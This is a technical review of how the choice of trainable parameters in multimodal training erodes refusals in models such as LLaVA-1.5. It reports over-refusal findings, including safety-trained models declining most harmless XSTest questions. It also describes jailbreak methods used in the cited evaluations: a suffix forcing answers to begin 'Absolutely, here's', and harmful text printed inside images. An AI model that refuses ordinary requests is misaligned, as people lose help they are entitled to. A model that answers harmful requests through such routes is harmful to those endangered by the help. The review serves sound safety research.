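# How the choice of trainable parameters affects the loss of language-model safety in multimodal training

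## The three training scopes and how safety loss is measured

A multimodal language model accepts images, sound or other input alongside text, and answers in text. Developers built many open models of this kind by connecting an existing language model, often one already trained to refuse harmful requests, to a second network that processes images or audio. They then trained the two to work together.

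Further training can weaken a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that a safety-trained model answered many more harmful requests after it had learned to handle images, even though they had filtered unsafe text and images out of the training data. Harmful data therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is the training scope, which is the choice of which weights (the numbers that training adjusts, also called parameters) the new training may change. A developer can train a small connecting network and leave the language model unchanged, add a limited number of trainable weights to the language model, or update the whole language model.

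### How a picture reaches the language model

Much of the research uses LLaVA, an open vision-language model from 2023, or its successor LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*. LLaVA-1.5 has three parts. The encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, a vision network that had already learned from images and their captions. It cuts an image of 336 by 336 pixels into squares 14 pixels wide, 576 of them, and turns each square into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The backbone is the language model that existed before any training on images, in this case Vicuna. In its 7-billion-parameter version Vicuna works with vectors of 4,096 numbers, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), so it cannot take the encoder's output as it stands. The projector converts one format into the other:

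h = W₂ · GELU(W₁z + b₁) + b₂

Here z is the encoder's vector for one square of the image, and h is the vector that enters the backbone. W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constants, and GELU is a smooth nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The backbone receives the projected image vectors and the text vectors as one sequence and writes its answer token by token. In *Keeping Yourself is Important in Downstream Tuning Multimodal Large Language Model*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) compare this to handling the image as a foreign language. A prompt without an image does not pass through the projector, so a frozen backbone keeps its text behaviour.

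Training usually has two stages, following the original LLaVA recipe from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). In stage 1, the model receives an image, and training raises the probability that the backbone assigns to the matching caption. Gradients pass back through the backbone, but training changes only the projector's weights. Stage 2, visual instruction tuning, is supervised training on images paired with questions and answers. It changes both the projector and the backbone, while the encoder stays frozen. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues used 558,000 image-caption pairs in stage 1 and 665,000 samples in stage 2, including some text-only ShareGPT conversations. The stages took about 6 and 20 hours, respectively, on eight A100 GPUs.

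Stage 1 appears to align image features with the backbone only roughly. Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, varied the amount of stage 1 data, ran stage 2 as usual and scored the results on 16 benchmarks. Using 10 to 20% of the pairs gave most of the benefit. They then replaced stage 1 with a projector computed from summary statistics of the image and text features, with no paired data. This beat the standard pipeline in three of seven combinations of encoder and backbone, and averaged 98% of its score in the other four. They interpret this to mean that the projector only has to place image features somewhere in the region of input that the backbone can use, and that joint training does the finer alignment. If they are right, most of the adaptation to images happens in the stage that trains the backbone's weights, including whichever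 weights produce its refusals.

Training only the projector is enough for some purposes. According to *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023), it was enough for LLaVA's chat demonstrations, though it took longer. Liu and colleagues were less satisfied with this approach. They point to InstructBLIP, whose instruction tuning changed only the connector, and which answered "yes" to a question that asked for a detailed explanation. They blamed ambiguous prompts in the training data and also the frozen language model, which left a small connector to control the length of the answers by itself. The reasons for training more of the model therefore concern capability, not safety.

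### Three scopes and their parameter counts

Projector-only training changes the projector while every backbone weight stays frozen. Full fine-tuning may change every backbone weight, normally together with the projector. Between them lies low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the backbone's own matrices and trains a small addition to some of them. In the notation of Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, with W′ for the new matrix, the update is

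W′ = W + (α/r)AB

where W is the frozen matrix with d rows and k columns, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The inner dimension r is the rank, and α is a constant that the developer sets in order to scale the addition. Usually A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the product AB is zero at first and the model begins exactly where its parent left off. Training then adjusts A and B only.

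This takes r(d + k) trainable numbers per matrix instead of dk. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries, so rank 16 means 131,072 trainable numbers, or 0.78% of that total. Rank 128 means 6.25% and rank 256 means 12.5%. Adding (α/r)AB to W can still change every entry of W, not just a fraction of them. The rank limits the change to a sum of at most r matrices, each the product of one column and one row.

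The parameter count for a whole model depends on the backbone's dimensions. A configuration file for Vicuna-7B v1.5 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 32 layers, a hidden size of 4,096, a feed-forward size of 11,008 and a vocabulary of 32,000. Each layer has four large matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 in the attention part and three of 4,096 by 11,008 in the feed-forward part. The figures below follow from these dimensions.

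| Scope in LLaVA-1.5 7B | Trainable weights in the projector | Trainable weights in or added to the backbone | Relative to the backbone's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projector-only training | 20,979,712 | 0 | 0% |
| LoRA, rank 128, all seven matrices per layer | 20,979,712 | 319,815,680 | 4.7% |
| Full fine-tuning | 20,979,712 | 6,738,415,616 | 100% |

The LoRA row matches *llava-v1.5-7b-lora*, the checkpoint that LLaVA's developers released on Hugging Face. Its adapter file is 640 MB, or 320 million parameters at two bytes each, and a separate 42 MB file of other trained weights is the right size for the projector. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) also trains LoRA adapters and the projector together on a frozen language model. "LoRA" in this literature therefore normally means LoRA plus the projector.

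The number of parameters that LoRA trains varies, however. Biderman and colleagues recount that the first applications of LoRA adapted only two of the attention matrices, and that adapting all seven matrices in each layer became common later. With Vicuna's dimensions and rank 128, adapting two matrices per layer gives 67 million trainable parameters, compared with 320 million for all seven. Rank 16 on those two gives 8.4 million, so a LoRA run can train fewer parameters than a projector-only run and still alter the backbone, which projector-only training cannot do. The library documentation on Hugging Face also describes a setting for training chosen modules in full alongside the adapters.

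Other scopes fall between these three. Huang and colleagues describe the usual trainable set as the connector plus selected layers of the language model, and they survey methods that mask updates to particular weights. The vision encoder is sometimes trained too. For example, a configuration file for LLaVA-1.6 on Hugging Face sets the encoder to train at a low learning rate.

Gröger and colleagues, writing in October 2026, call it standard to train the projector first and then the full multimodal model jointly. They give LLaVA, Molmo, InternVL and the Qwen-VL series as examples, though single releases in these families may differ. Smaller research projects still follow LLaVA-1.5 closely. *SAISA* (2025) trains the projector alone and then the projector with the language model, and *ViCA* (2026) reuses both stages and both datasets. Full fine-tuning after a projector-only warm-up is thus the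 usual scope where a separate backbone exists. A model pretrained on text and images together from the start falls outside this scheme. Researchers can test how safe it is with and without an image, but they can't measure a loss of safety because it has no text-only parent to compare it with.

### Permission to change, distance moved, change in behaviour

The table counts the weights that training may change. It doesn't measure how far those weights move or how much the model's behaviour changes. Discussions of safety loss often confuse these three quantities.

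How far training moves the weights depends on the data, the number of steps and the learning rate. The supplement to the LLaVA-1.5 paper (Liu, 2024) gives a learning rate of 0.00002 for full fine-tuning in stage 2. The project's release notes, mirrored by SourceForge (2023), give 0.0002 for LoRA, ten times as much, with rank 128 and α = 256, so the factor α/r doubles the product AB. LoRA has about a twentieth as many trainable weights in the backbone, but it doesn't necessarily move the backbone a twentieth as far. Biderman and colleagues found LoRA very sensitive to the learning rate, the rank, the scaling and the choice of matrices, so a difference between one LoRA run and one full run may come more from these settings than from the scope. Researchers can measure the distance directly, for instance by the size of W′ − W.

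Behaviour is harder to predict from either number. Two changes of equal size can move a matrix in different directions, and one may weaken refusal while the other leaves it intact. A single run can also affect some behaviours more than others. Lee and colleagues found that safety fell sharply during adaptation to images, while scores on general language tasks stayed close to the parent model's. Projector-only training leaves the backbone's weights unchanged, yet the model may still answer a harmful request presented as an image. This may happen because the backbone's refusal training never covered such inputs. It is not safety forgetting if that term means a fall in safe behaviour caused by later changes to the backbone's weights.

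To test the claim that safety loss grows with the amount of change to the language model (a dose-response relation), researchers must first define that amount. They could use rank, the number of trainable weights, the learning rate, the number of training steps, or the measured distance from the original model, but these do not necessarily increase together.

### How refusal gets into a backbone

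After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it is given, including harmful requests. Developers then train it to refuse such requests. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, which makes refusals more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits the second model and trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

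These methods train refusal into matrices that visual instruction tuning may later adjust, rather than into a separate module. The data used for visual instruction tuning contains few or no refusals.

Backbones also differ in how much of this training they have had, and therefore in how much safety they can lose. Lee and colleagues chose Llama-2-Chat as their main backbone because it had been safety-trained, including with RLHF. To isolate the effect of preference training, they also used Tulu-2, which has the same architecture but only supervised fine-tuning. Vicuna v1.5, the usual LLaVA-1.5 backbone, is also a supervised model. According to a copy of its model card hosted by PaddleNLP, it is Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. Vicuna presumably learned to refuse by imitating the refusals in those chats. LLaVA-1.5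 thus starts with weaker safeguards than Llama-2-Chat, so results on the two may differ.

### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, or ASR. A researcher sends the model a set of harmful requests and counts the responses that fail:

ASR = (responses that count as unsafe or as non-refusals) / (harmful requests sent)

Some harmful requests are plain, and others use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusal. A lower attack success rate (ASR) is better. Studies differ in what they count as a successful attack, but two ways of deciding are common.

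One method is string matching, in which a program searches the response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts every response without them as a successful attack. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it misclassifies some responses. It records a refusal when the model apologizes and then gives the harmful instructions, and a successful attack when the model misreads the picture and talks about something harmless.

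The other way is to have a classifier model judge the content. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. A classifier can catch the apology followed by instructions, and it should not flag the harmless misreading. But its own errors affect the figure, and a model too confused to produce usable instructions looks safe. This complicates comparisons between training scopes, because if one scope yields a model that reads images poorly, string matching may overstate how dangerous that model is, while a classifier may overstate how well behaved it is.

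The choice of requests matters as much as the scoring. Lee and colleagues ran text-only tests, SorryBench and WildJailbreak, and multimodal tests, in which the prompt includes an image. Only the text-only tests allow a before-and-after comparison with the parent, because the parent cannot take an image. A high multimodal ASR therefore does not by itself show that safety was lost. Averages can also hide large differences between benchmarks. One of their models, which learned image tasks and safety examples in the same run, had an average multimodal ASR of 3.1%, but its ASR was 39.5% on SIUO and below 0.5% on the other two benchmarks.

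A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero, so studies also need to report over-refusal, the share of safe requests that the model turns down. The usual benchmark is XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). When Lee and colleagues gave an image-adapted Llama-2-Chat a separate round of safety training at the end, ASR fell to 0.7% on both the text-only and the multimodal tests, but the model now refused 73.2% of the safe XSTest questions. Its average on three benchmarks of image understanding also fell from 64.3 to about 42, almost entirely because its score on one of them, MME, fell from 61.2 to 2.0. The other two scores fell by only a few points, so this looks more like a failure to answer in the format MME expects than a general loss of image understanding, though we can't be sure from the scores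 alone.

The parent model, Llama-2-Chat, also distinguished poorly between safe and harmful requests. It refused 68.0% of the safe questions before any training on images, and 19.6% after adaptation to images with no added safety training. Some of the rise in ASR over the same training may therefore have occurred because the model became less likely to refuse any request, safe or harmful, rather than because it became worse at telling them apart. Comparing the two rates directly can't show how much, because the ASR came from Llama Guard and the over-refusal rate from a keyword search.

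## Projector-only training with a frozen backbone

Projector-only training cannot cause safety forgetting on text-only prompts, because the model processes them without the projector and the backbone's weights stay the same. When a prompt includes an image, refusals can still fall, even though the backbone has not changed.

### Why answers to text stay the same

Projector-only training changes the projector's weights and leaves the backbone's weights, including its table of text embeddings, unchanged. When a user sends text without an image, the software adds the system prompt and the chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), splits the result into tokens and looks up an embedding for each. The backbone then computes a probability for every possible next token. None of these steps uses the projector. If the backbone's weights, the system prompt and the template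 all match the parent model's, every possible answer has the same probability as in the parent, so the expected attack success rate (ASR) on any text-only test is also the same.

A frozen backbone also keeps the parent model's faults, such as Llama-2-Chat's tendency to refuse safe questions. Freezing only some of the layers doesn't guarantee that the parent's behavior is preserved, since changing any layer can alter the model's answers.

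Several things can invalidate this argument in practice. Developers often add new tokens to mark where an image begins and ends, and if training updates their embeddings, or the whole embedding table, θ changes. In *Projector Is All You Train*, Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) avoided this in a set of models for 3D objects. They added two boundary tokens, set their embeddings to the mean of the existing ones and froze them. The models never have to produce these tokens, so the entire backbone could stay frozen.

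The system prompt is easier to overlook. Iskandar and colleagues began each training example with a message such as an instruction to answer a question about the given 3D object. If a developer left a message like that in place for ordinary chat, the backbone would receive a different prompt from its parent, and refusals might differ for that reason alone. A conversation that included an image in an earlier turn is not text-only either, because the image vectors are still in the context. Random sampling and small numerical differences between software set-ups can also make two runs of identical weights give different outputs, so a measured difference of a point or so is compatible with a true difference of zero.

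The argument applies only to text, because an image reaches the backbone in a form that its safety training never included. Each text token enters as one of a fixed list of vectors (32,000 in Vicuna's case), whereas a projector can output any vector in the same space. The frozen backbone still computes the same function, but on inputs far from those on which it learned to refuse. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trained adapters for frozen text-only models and found that the adapter's output enters nearly orthogonal to the text tokens (with almost no direction in common) and merges with them over the following layers.

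Iskandar and colleagues compare projector training to prompt engineering because the projector learns whatever input vectors make a frozen model give the right answers. Visual instruction data contains almost no refusals, so training rewards vectors that get the backbone to answer. One could conjecture that some of these vectors also make the backbone more likely to answer harmful requests, in which case projector training could weaken refusals on images without changing the backbone.

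### The text difference and the image difference

Two quantities need separate measurement:

Text difference = ASR(multimodal model, text only) − ASR(backbone, text only)

Image difference = ASR(multimodal model, request with an image) − ASR(multimodal model, same request without an image)

Projector-only training leaves the backbone unchanged, so the text difference (between the original backbone and the finished model, both on text) is zero. Any loss of safety must therefore appear in the image difference (between the finished model on text and on images). Training the backbone, whether through LoRA or in full, can make both differences non-zero. Many papers report only their sum, which is the gap between the original backbone on text and the finished model on images.

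The main comparison in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) is between text-only Vicuna-7B and LLaVA-1.5 with images. Averaged over seven tests, Vicuna gave unsafe answers to 12.4% of harmful prompts and LLaVA to 50.4%. The LLaVA model was the LoRA version, so the 38-point difference combines any effect of LoRA's changes to the backbone with any effect of the images. The comparison does not include a result for LLaVA without an image, which would separate the two effects.

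Measuring the image difference also requires keeping the request the same, and the popular benchmarks tend to change it. MM-SafetyBench has a text-only version, which writes out the harmful request, and image versions, in which a neutral sentence refers to a picture or printed phrase that carries the harmful part. *SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of released models on both. Qwen-VL-Chat's ASR rose from 3.57% on text to 26.79% when the image combined a picture with a printed phrase, while LLaVA-1.5's fell from 34.52% to 17.26%. The fall is not good evidence that images made LLaVA safer, because the model may have failed to connect the neutral sentence with the phrase in the image, in which case it had no harmful request to answer.

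*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) uses a cleaner design, keeping the words of each request fixed and varying only whether an image was attached, with the same canvas for every prompt. On three of four commercially hosted models, adding the canvas changed the refusal rate by at most 2 percentage points for plainly neutral requests, but by 23 to 51 points for harmless requests that sound risky. The canvas contained no information about the request, so a large part of the difference between refusal rates with and without an image can come from the mere presence of an image. However, the result covers only harmless prompts, and it cannot show which training scope produces the effect because the researchers had no access to the models' weights or training. It suggests measuring the effect of adding an image on safe requests as well as harmful ones.

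### A comparison on 3D models

Iskandar and colleagues asked whether the usual second stage, which trains the backbone, is necessary. Their models take a point cloud, a set of 8,192 coloured points sampled from the surface of an object. A frozen encoder called Point-BERT turns it into 513 vectors, and a three-layer projector maps these into the backbone's input space. The three backbones were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which handles only text, and Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which already handle images but not point clouds.

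Each backbone had two training runs, one that trained only the projector and one that also trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on every linear layer. With Llama, the projector had 10.9 million trainable parameters and the adapters added 41.9 million. Every run lasted 16 hours on a single A100 GPU and used the same data in the same order. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over two ways of asking what the object is, and scores on two text benchmarks: IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

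| Backbone | ModelNet40: projector only / joint | Objaverse: projector only / joint | OmniObject3D: projector only / joint | IFEval: original backbone / after joint training | GSM8K: original backbone / after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 / 53.6 | 64.0 / 63.2 | 44.9 / 39.8 | 72.5 / 10.4 | 87.0 / 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 59.6 / 58.9 | 60.9 / 69.9 | 40.7 / 47.7 | 80.4 / 38.8 | 90.9 / 82.0 |
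| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0 / 55.7 | 70.9 / 70.7 | 43.5 / 48.1 | 83.6 / 67.8 | 92.3 / 92.3 |

Projector-only training scored higher than joint training on ModelNet40 with all three backbones. Joint training scored higher on OmniObject3D with both Qwen models, and nine points higher on Objaverse with the smaller one. The two methods scored almost the same on a captioning test. Each configuration had a single run, and accuracy moved by several points between checkpoints (the projector-only Llama model fell from 70.1 to 64.0 on Objaverse in the last four hours), so the smaller gaps mean little. Iskandar and colleagues conclude that adapting the language model is unnecessary. Their figures mostly support this for recognising and describing 3D objects, though a developer using a Qwen backbone who cared about OmniObject3D might reasonably choose joint training.

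Part of the advantage of projector-only training is speed. With Llama, it processed about 27,100 samples an hour, compared with about 12,500 for joint training. The ratio was also close to two for the other backbones. Because Iskandar and colleagues matched the runs by time, the projector-only models saw roughly twice as much data. At equal numbers of samples, projector-only training was still more efficient on ModelNet40 but less so on Objaverse.

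Of these results, the damage to language ability is the most relevant to safety. After joint training, the Llama backbone could no longer write coherent answers to open-ended questions, and its score on the coding benchmark HumanEval fell from 64.0 to zero. The larger Qwen model kept its mathematical ability but lost about 16 points on instruction following. Iskandar and colleagues set the LoRA learning rate for Llama at 0.0002, ten times the rate for the Qwen models, because the original rates had produced a poor 3D model. Llama's collapse may be due more to that setting than to Llama itself or LoRA. The projector-only scores on these text benchmarks did not need to be measured because, by the argument above, they are the same as the original backbone's.

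They ran no safety test, so their results don't show how often any of these models refuses a harmful request, either in plain text or with a point cloud attached. The projector-only models refuse text-only requests as often as the original backbone does, because its weights are frozen, but their refusal rate with a point cloud attached is unknown. For the jointly trained models, benchmark losses are not a substitute for a safety result, and the Llama backbone's incoherent answers would make both keyword searches and classifiers unreliable for measuring refusals.

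A developer could train jointly and then try to restore the backbone by removing the LoRA adapters and keeping the projector. Iskandar and colleagues tested this on their finished joint models. On ModelNet40, with the question "What is this?", the Llama model's score fell from 49.7 to 36.0, well below the 62.0 of the model trained with a frozen backbone throughout. The projector had come to rely on the adapted weights, so removing the adapters recovers the original text behaviour but considerably reduces 3D skill.

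### What a frozen backbone costs in skill

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* extends the evidence from point clouds of single objects, which are a narrow domain, to ordinary images and much larger models. With about 50 million adapter parameters, a frozen text model of 743 billion parameters scored 71.4% on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, and 56.8% on its harder version, MMMU-Pro. Two unrelated backbones gave nearly the same results. Some abilities did not appear at any size. For instance, none of the models learned to compare images, and the adapters' training data contained no such comparisons.

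That limit may come from the data as much as from the frozen weights, since the researchers attribute it to gaps in the training set. Liu and colleagues' criticism that InstructBLIP's connector is overburdened applies more specifically to projector-only training. Capable backbones have probably made this less of a problem, because a model that already follows instructions well needs less help from the connector. On current evidence, freezing the backbone harms perception only modestly, but it is uncertain how much it limits anything the backbone could not already do in text.

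### How far image vectors lie from text vectors

If images weaken refusals because their vectors are unfamiliar to the backbone, models whose image vectors lie further from text should be less safe. Yang and colleagues tested this with an existing measure, the modality integration rate (MIR):

MIR = log Σₖ FID(ω(αₖvₖ), ω(αₖtₖ))

Here vₖ and tₖ are the sets of image and text vectors at layer k of the backbone. The factor αₖ rescales them so that text vectors have an average length of 1, and ω removes outliers. FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares the means and covariances of the two sets, so it is small when they have similar centers and spreads. A high MIR means a wide gap between the image and text vectors.

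They computed MIR for several open models, including two versions of LLaVA-1.5, ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4, and compared it with the unsafe rate, the share of answers that a judge model marked as harmful. MIR correlated with the unsafe rate at 0.71 when measured after fine-tuning and at 0.78 when measured after stage 1, which trains only the projector. The two MIR measurements correlated with each other at 0.93, so the gap appears during projector training and largely persists through fine-tuning. However, these correlations are weak evidence that the gap causes unsafe answers, because they come from a handful of models that also differ in data and design.

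Their intervention is better evidence. MIR is too expensive and unstable to use as a training target, so they added a simpler penalty to the stage 1 loss, the average squared distance between every image vector and every text vector in a pair:

L = L_caption + α · (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

In the ReGap penalty, m and n are the numbers of image and text vectors, and α keeps the penalty about the same size as the captioning loss. The penalty acts on the backbone's input, which the projector directly controls. Without it, distances between image and text vectors in LLaVA-1.5 were more than 30 times the distances among text vectors. Stage 2 then followed the standard procedure.

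For LLaVA-1.5 with LoRA, the unsafe rate on harmful prompts paired with related photographs fell from 68.3% to 52.0%, and the average across all seven tests fell from 50.4% to 44.8%. The rate barely changed on FigStep (59.0% to 58.8%), which prints the harmful request inside the image as text. ShareGPT4V's average fell from 39.5% to 30.6%, and MiniGPT-4's average on three tests fell from 54.4% to 30.1%. Applying the penalty in stage 2 instead had little effect, and in some runs it severely damaged the model.

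The two versions of each model were meant to differ only in how the projector was trained in stage 1, so projector training can evidently affect safety on images substantially. Much of the unsafe rate remained, however, so it cannot be the whole explanation. In Yang and colleagues' table, the best combination of ReGap with other defences has an average unsafe rate of 33.5%, against 12.4% for text-only Vicuna. This contradicts the claim in their introduction that such combinations bring models level with text-only ones on every benchmark. Performance on ordinary image tasks was slightly lower, averaging 48.5 instead of 49.6 over ten benchmarks, with the largest loss on a test of reading text in pictures.

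All of these safety tests came after stage 2, so they don't measure a model whose backbone stayed frozen throughout training. The LoRA weights may also have developed differently with each of the two projectors.

### Text refusal directions on images and video

A wide gap at the input does not necessarily mean that the backbone's refusal mechanism is out of reach for images. Earlier work on text models had found that refusal depends heavily on one direction in the space of internal activations. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, checked whether the direction carries over. They gave each multimodal model 100 harmful and 100 harmless text instructions, kept the cases where it refused the former and accepted the latter, and subtracted the average activation on acceptance from the average on refusal. The result, scaled to length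 1, is the refusal direction d. They then amplified it while the model described images:

h′ = h + α⟨h, d⟩d

where h is the activation at one layer and ⟨h, d⟩ measures how far it already points towards refusal. In most layers of the three models they examined first, this raised refusals of unsafe images more than refusals of safe ones. The direction came entirely from text, so the models must represent harmfulness in images and in text in partly the same way.

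In Gemma 3, the activations for both safe and unsafe images pointed strongly towards refusal before any steering, apparently because all images share a component along that direction. Amplifying this component pushes the model to refuse everything, and Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images under one version of the method. D'Incà and colleagues estimated the shared component by averaging the activations for randomly coloured images, then subtracted it. With this correction and a rule for choosing the layer and strength, refusals of unsafe images rose from 14.2% to 78.5% in Qwen3-VL and from 0.2% to 68.1% in Molmo2, while refusals of safe images stayed at 2.2% and 7.3%. On a video jailbreak test, Qwen3-VL improved from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL 3.5 improved only from 4.7% to 11.9%. Qwen3.5's gains came with a drop in its MMMU score from 50.8 to 38.2.

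This casts doubt on the simplest version of the unfamiliar-input explanation. If image vectors merely pushed the backbone away from its region of refusal, the images in Gemma 3 should point away from the refusal direction, but they pointed towards it. The model still refused only 18.2% of the unsafe images. The information about harm seems to be present but too weak, or too mixed up with other image features, to trigger a refusal.

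Whether the harmful content is in the text or the image seems to matter as much. In another test, D'Incà and colleagues kept the same harmful images and changed the accompanying text. Molmo2 refused 89.4% of the time when the text was harmful, but 17.2% when the text was a neutral question about how to perform the activity in the picture. Qwen3-VL refused 94.7% and 62.0% of the time, respectively. A backbone can thus still refuse most harmful text when an image is present, yet fail to refuse requests that only the image makes harmful. These rates are based on keyword counts, and the models come largely from families that train the backbone jointly, so the exact rates may not hold for frozen backbones. The steering changes no weights, so it is compatible with projector-only training.

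### Training the projector during preference tuning

Another remedy is to include the projector in safety training. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues built SPA-VL, a dataset of about 100,000 questions about images, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used 30,000 of these to train LLaVA-1.5 with DPO, once updating only the language model and once updating the projector as well.

On AdvBench, a text-only test, both versions failed on almost nothing, as expected, because the projector isn't used for text. With images, training the projector lowered the average ASR on MM-SafetyBench from 1.64% to 0.60%. Most of the drop came from images combining a picture with a printed phrase, where the rate fell from 5.36% to 1.19%. The percentages fit a set of 168 questions, in which case failures fell from nine to two. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with PPO, a reinforcement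 learning method, the average fell by only 0.15 points, and the rate on the combined images rose from 1.79% to 2.98%. They conclude that training the projector consistently helps on tests with images and suggest that it improves the detection of harmful content, but the numbers are too small to show a consistent benefit.

Every run trained the language model, so the comparison shows only that a projector may add a little to safety training. It does not test whether preference tuning of the projector alone, with the backbone frozen, could close the image difference.

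### Released models with frozen text weights

The best-known case is Llama 3.2 Vision. Meta (2024) left the language model's parameters unchanged while training the image adapter, to keep text abilities intact and offer a direct replacement for Llama 3.1. The adapter adds cross-attention layers between the frozen layers, which let the text vectors draw on the image features, whereas LLaVA passes image features to the language model as input vectors alongside the text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer. These layers add about 100 billion parameters to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, and Meta trained the image encoder too. By number of trainable parameters, this would be among the heaviest forms of multimodal training, yet none of those parameters is used to answer a text-only prompt.

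*PolyJailbreak* (2025) accordingly describes the model's refusals on text as unaffected, in contrast to LLaVA-1.5, which answered more harmful text requests than Vicuna did. However, according to IBM's *Meta Llama 3.2 models now available on watsonx*, the 11B and 90B vision models scored slightly higher on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge than the 8B and 70B Llama 3.1 models. Identical weights should score the same under identical conditions. Different evaluation settings could explain the gap, as could a later change to the text weights. Anyone with the model files can check whether the text weights changed by removing the cross-attention layers and comparing the remaining weights with Llama 3.1.

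Llama 3.2 Vision is a poor test of how images affect a backbone that has had no safety training on images, because Meta also trained the model to be safe with images. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes supervised and preference-based training after the adapter stage and cites the model card on synthetic examples meant to protect against adversarial images. If the text weights stayed frozen throughout, the changes from that training must be in the adapter and the encoder.

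InstructBLIP had no comparable protection in its instruction tuning, which changed only the connector. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the 7B version had an ASR of 27.38% on the text-only part of MM-SafetyBench, 27.38% with a printed phrase, 25.00% with a phrase and a picture, and 13.10% with a picture alone. These results are weak evidence that images did not make the model less safe, because the image versions reword the request and a model that reads images poorly will miss some of the harmful content. The text-only ASR is still high. Because the backbone was frozen, it should score about the same on its own with the same prompt format, but Zhang and colleagues did not include it in their comparison.

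## LLaVA-1.5 trained with LoRA and with full fine-tuning

Once training changes the backbone, a model can refuse fewer harmful requests in plain text as well as those with images. In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) compared versions of LLaVA-1.5 trained on the same multimodal data with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The LoRA versions answered more harmful requests, even though LoRA trains only about a twentieth as many backbone weights in the 7B model.

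### Refusals on text

Zong and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5 and its backbone, Vicuna v1.5, the same text without images, so their results compare the models only on text inputs. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions using the official weights. For LoRA, these are presumably the checkpoints that LLaVA's developers released on Hugging Face. The models always output the most probable next token, which removes random variation between repeated tests.

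AdvBench is a list of instructions to do or write something harmful. Zong and colleagues sent each instruction unchanged and then with a simple jailbreak, a suffix telling the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's". From XSTest they used 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that only sound dangerous. They scored all the responses by string matching. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model answered. Lower is safer in the first three columns, and higher is better in the last. Zong and colleagues retrained the "cleaned data" models after removing harmful samples from the training set.

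| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, with suffix | XSTest, unsafe | XSTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (backbone) | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-7B, full fine-tuning | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-7B, LoRA | 10.62 | 82.31 | 31.0 | 88.0 |
| LLaVA-7B, full, cleaned data | 5.77 | 73.27 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
| LLaVA-7B, LoRA, cleaned data | 5.96 | 75.96 | 21.5 | 88.0 |
| Vicuna-13B (backbone) | 0.38 | 49.81 | 5.5 | 75.2 |
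| LLaVA-13B, full fine-tuning | 2.12 | 74.23 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-13B, LoRA | 4.42 | 82.69 | 14.5 | 86.0 |
| LLaVA-13B, full, cleaned data | 1.73 | 63.46 | 6.5 | 83.2 |
| LLaVA-13B, LoRA, cleaned data | 0.96 | 63.27 | 10.5 | 84.8 |

With the original data, LoRA was less safe than full fine-tuning on all three harmful tests at both sizes. It also had no clear advantage in vision. On two benchmarks of questions about images, the 7B model averaged 61.4 after full fine-tuning and 60.3 after LoRA, and the 13B model averaged 64.6 and 64.9, respectively.

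Full fine-tuning and LoRA also made the models more willing to answer safe questions. The share of safe XSTest prompts a model answers minus the share of unsafe ones is a crude measure of how well it tells them apart, and both shares here come from the same scoring method. At 7B, this margin was 64.5 points for Vicuna, 64.7 for LLaVA after full fine-tuning and 57.0 after LoRA. By this measure, full fine-tuning made the 7B model more compliant in general but no worse at distinguishing harmful requests, while LoRA made it more compliant and worse at distinguishing them. At 13B, neither method reduced the margin, which was 69.7 points for Vicuna, 75.2 after full fine-tuning and 71.5 after LoRA. Much of what Zong and colleagues describe as forgotten safety could therefore be a lower general tendency to refuse. This may still matter to a developer, since the models do answer more harmful requests.

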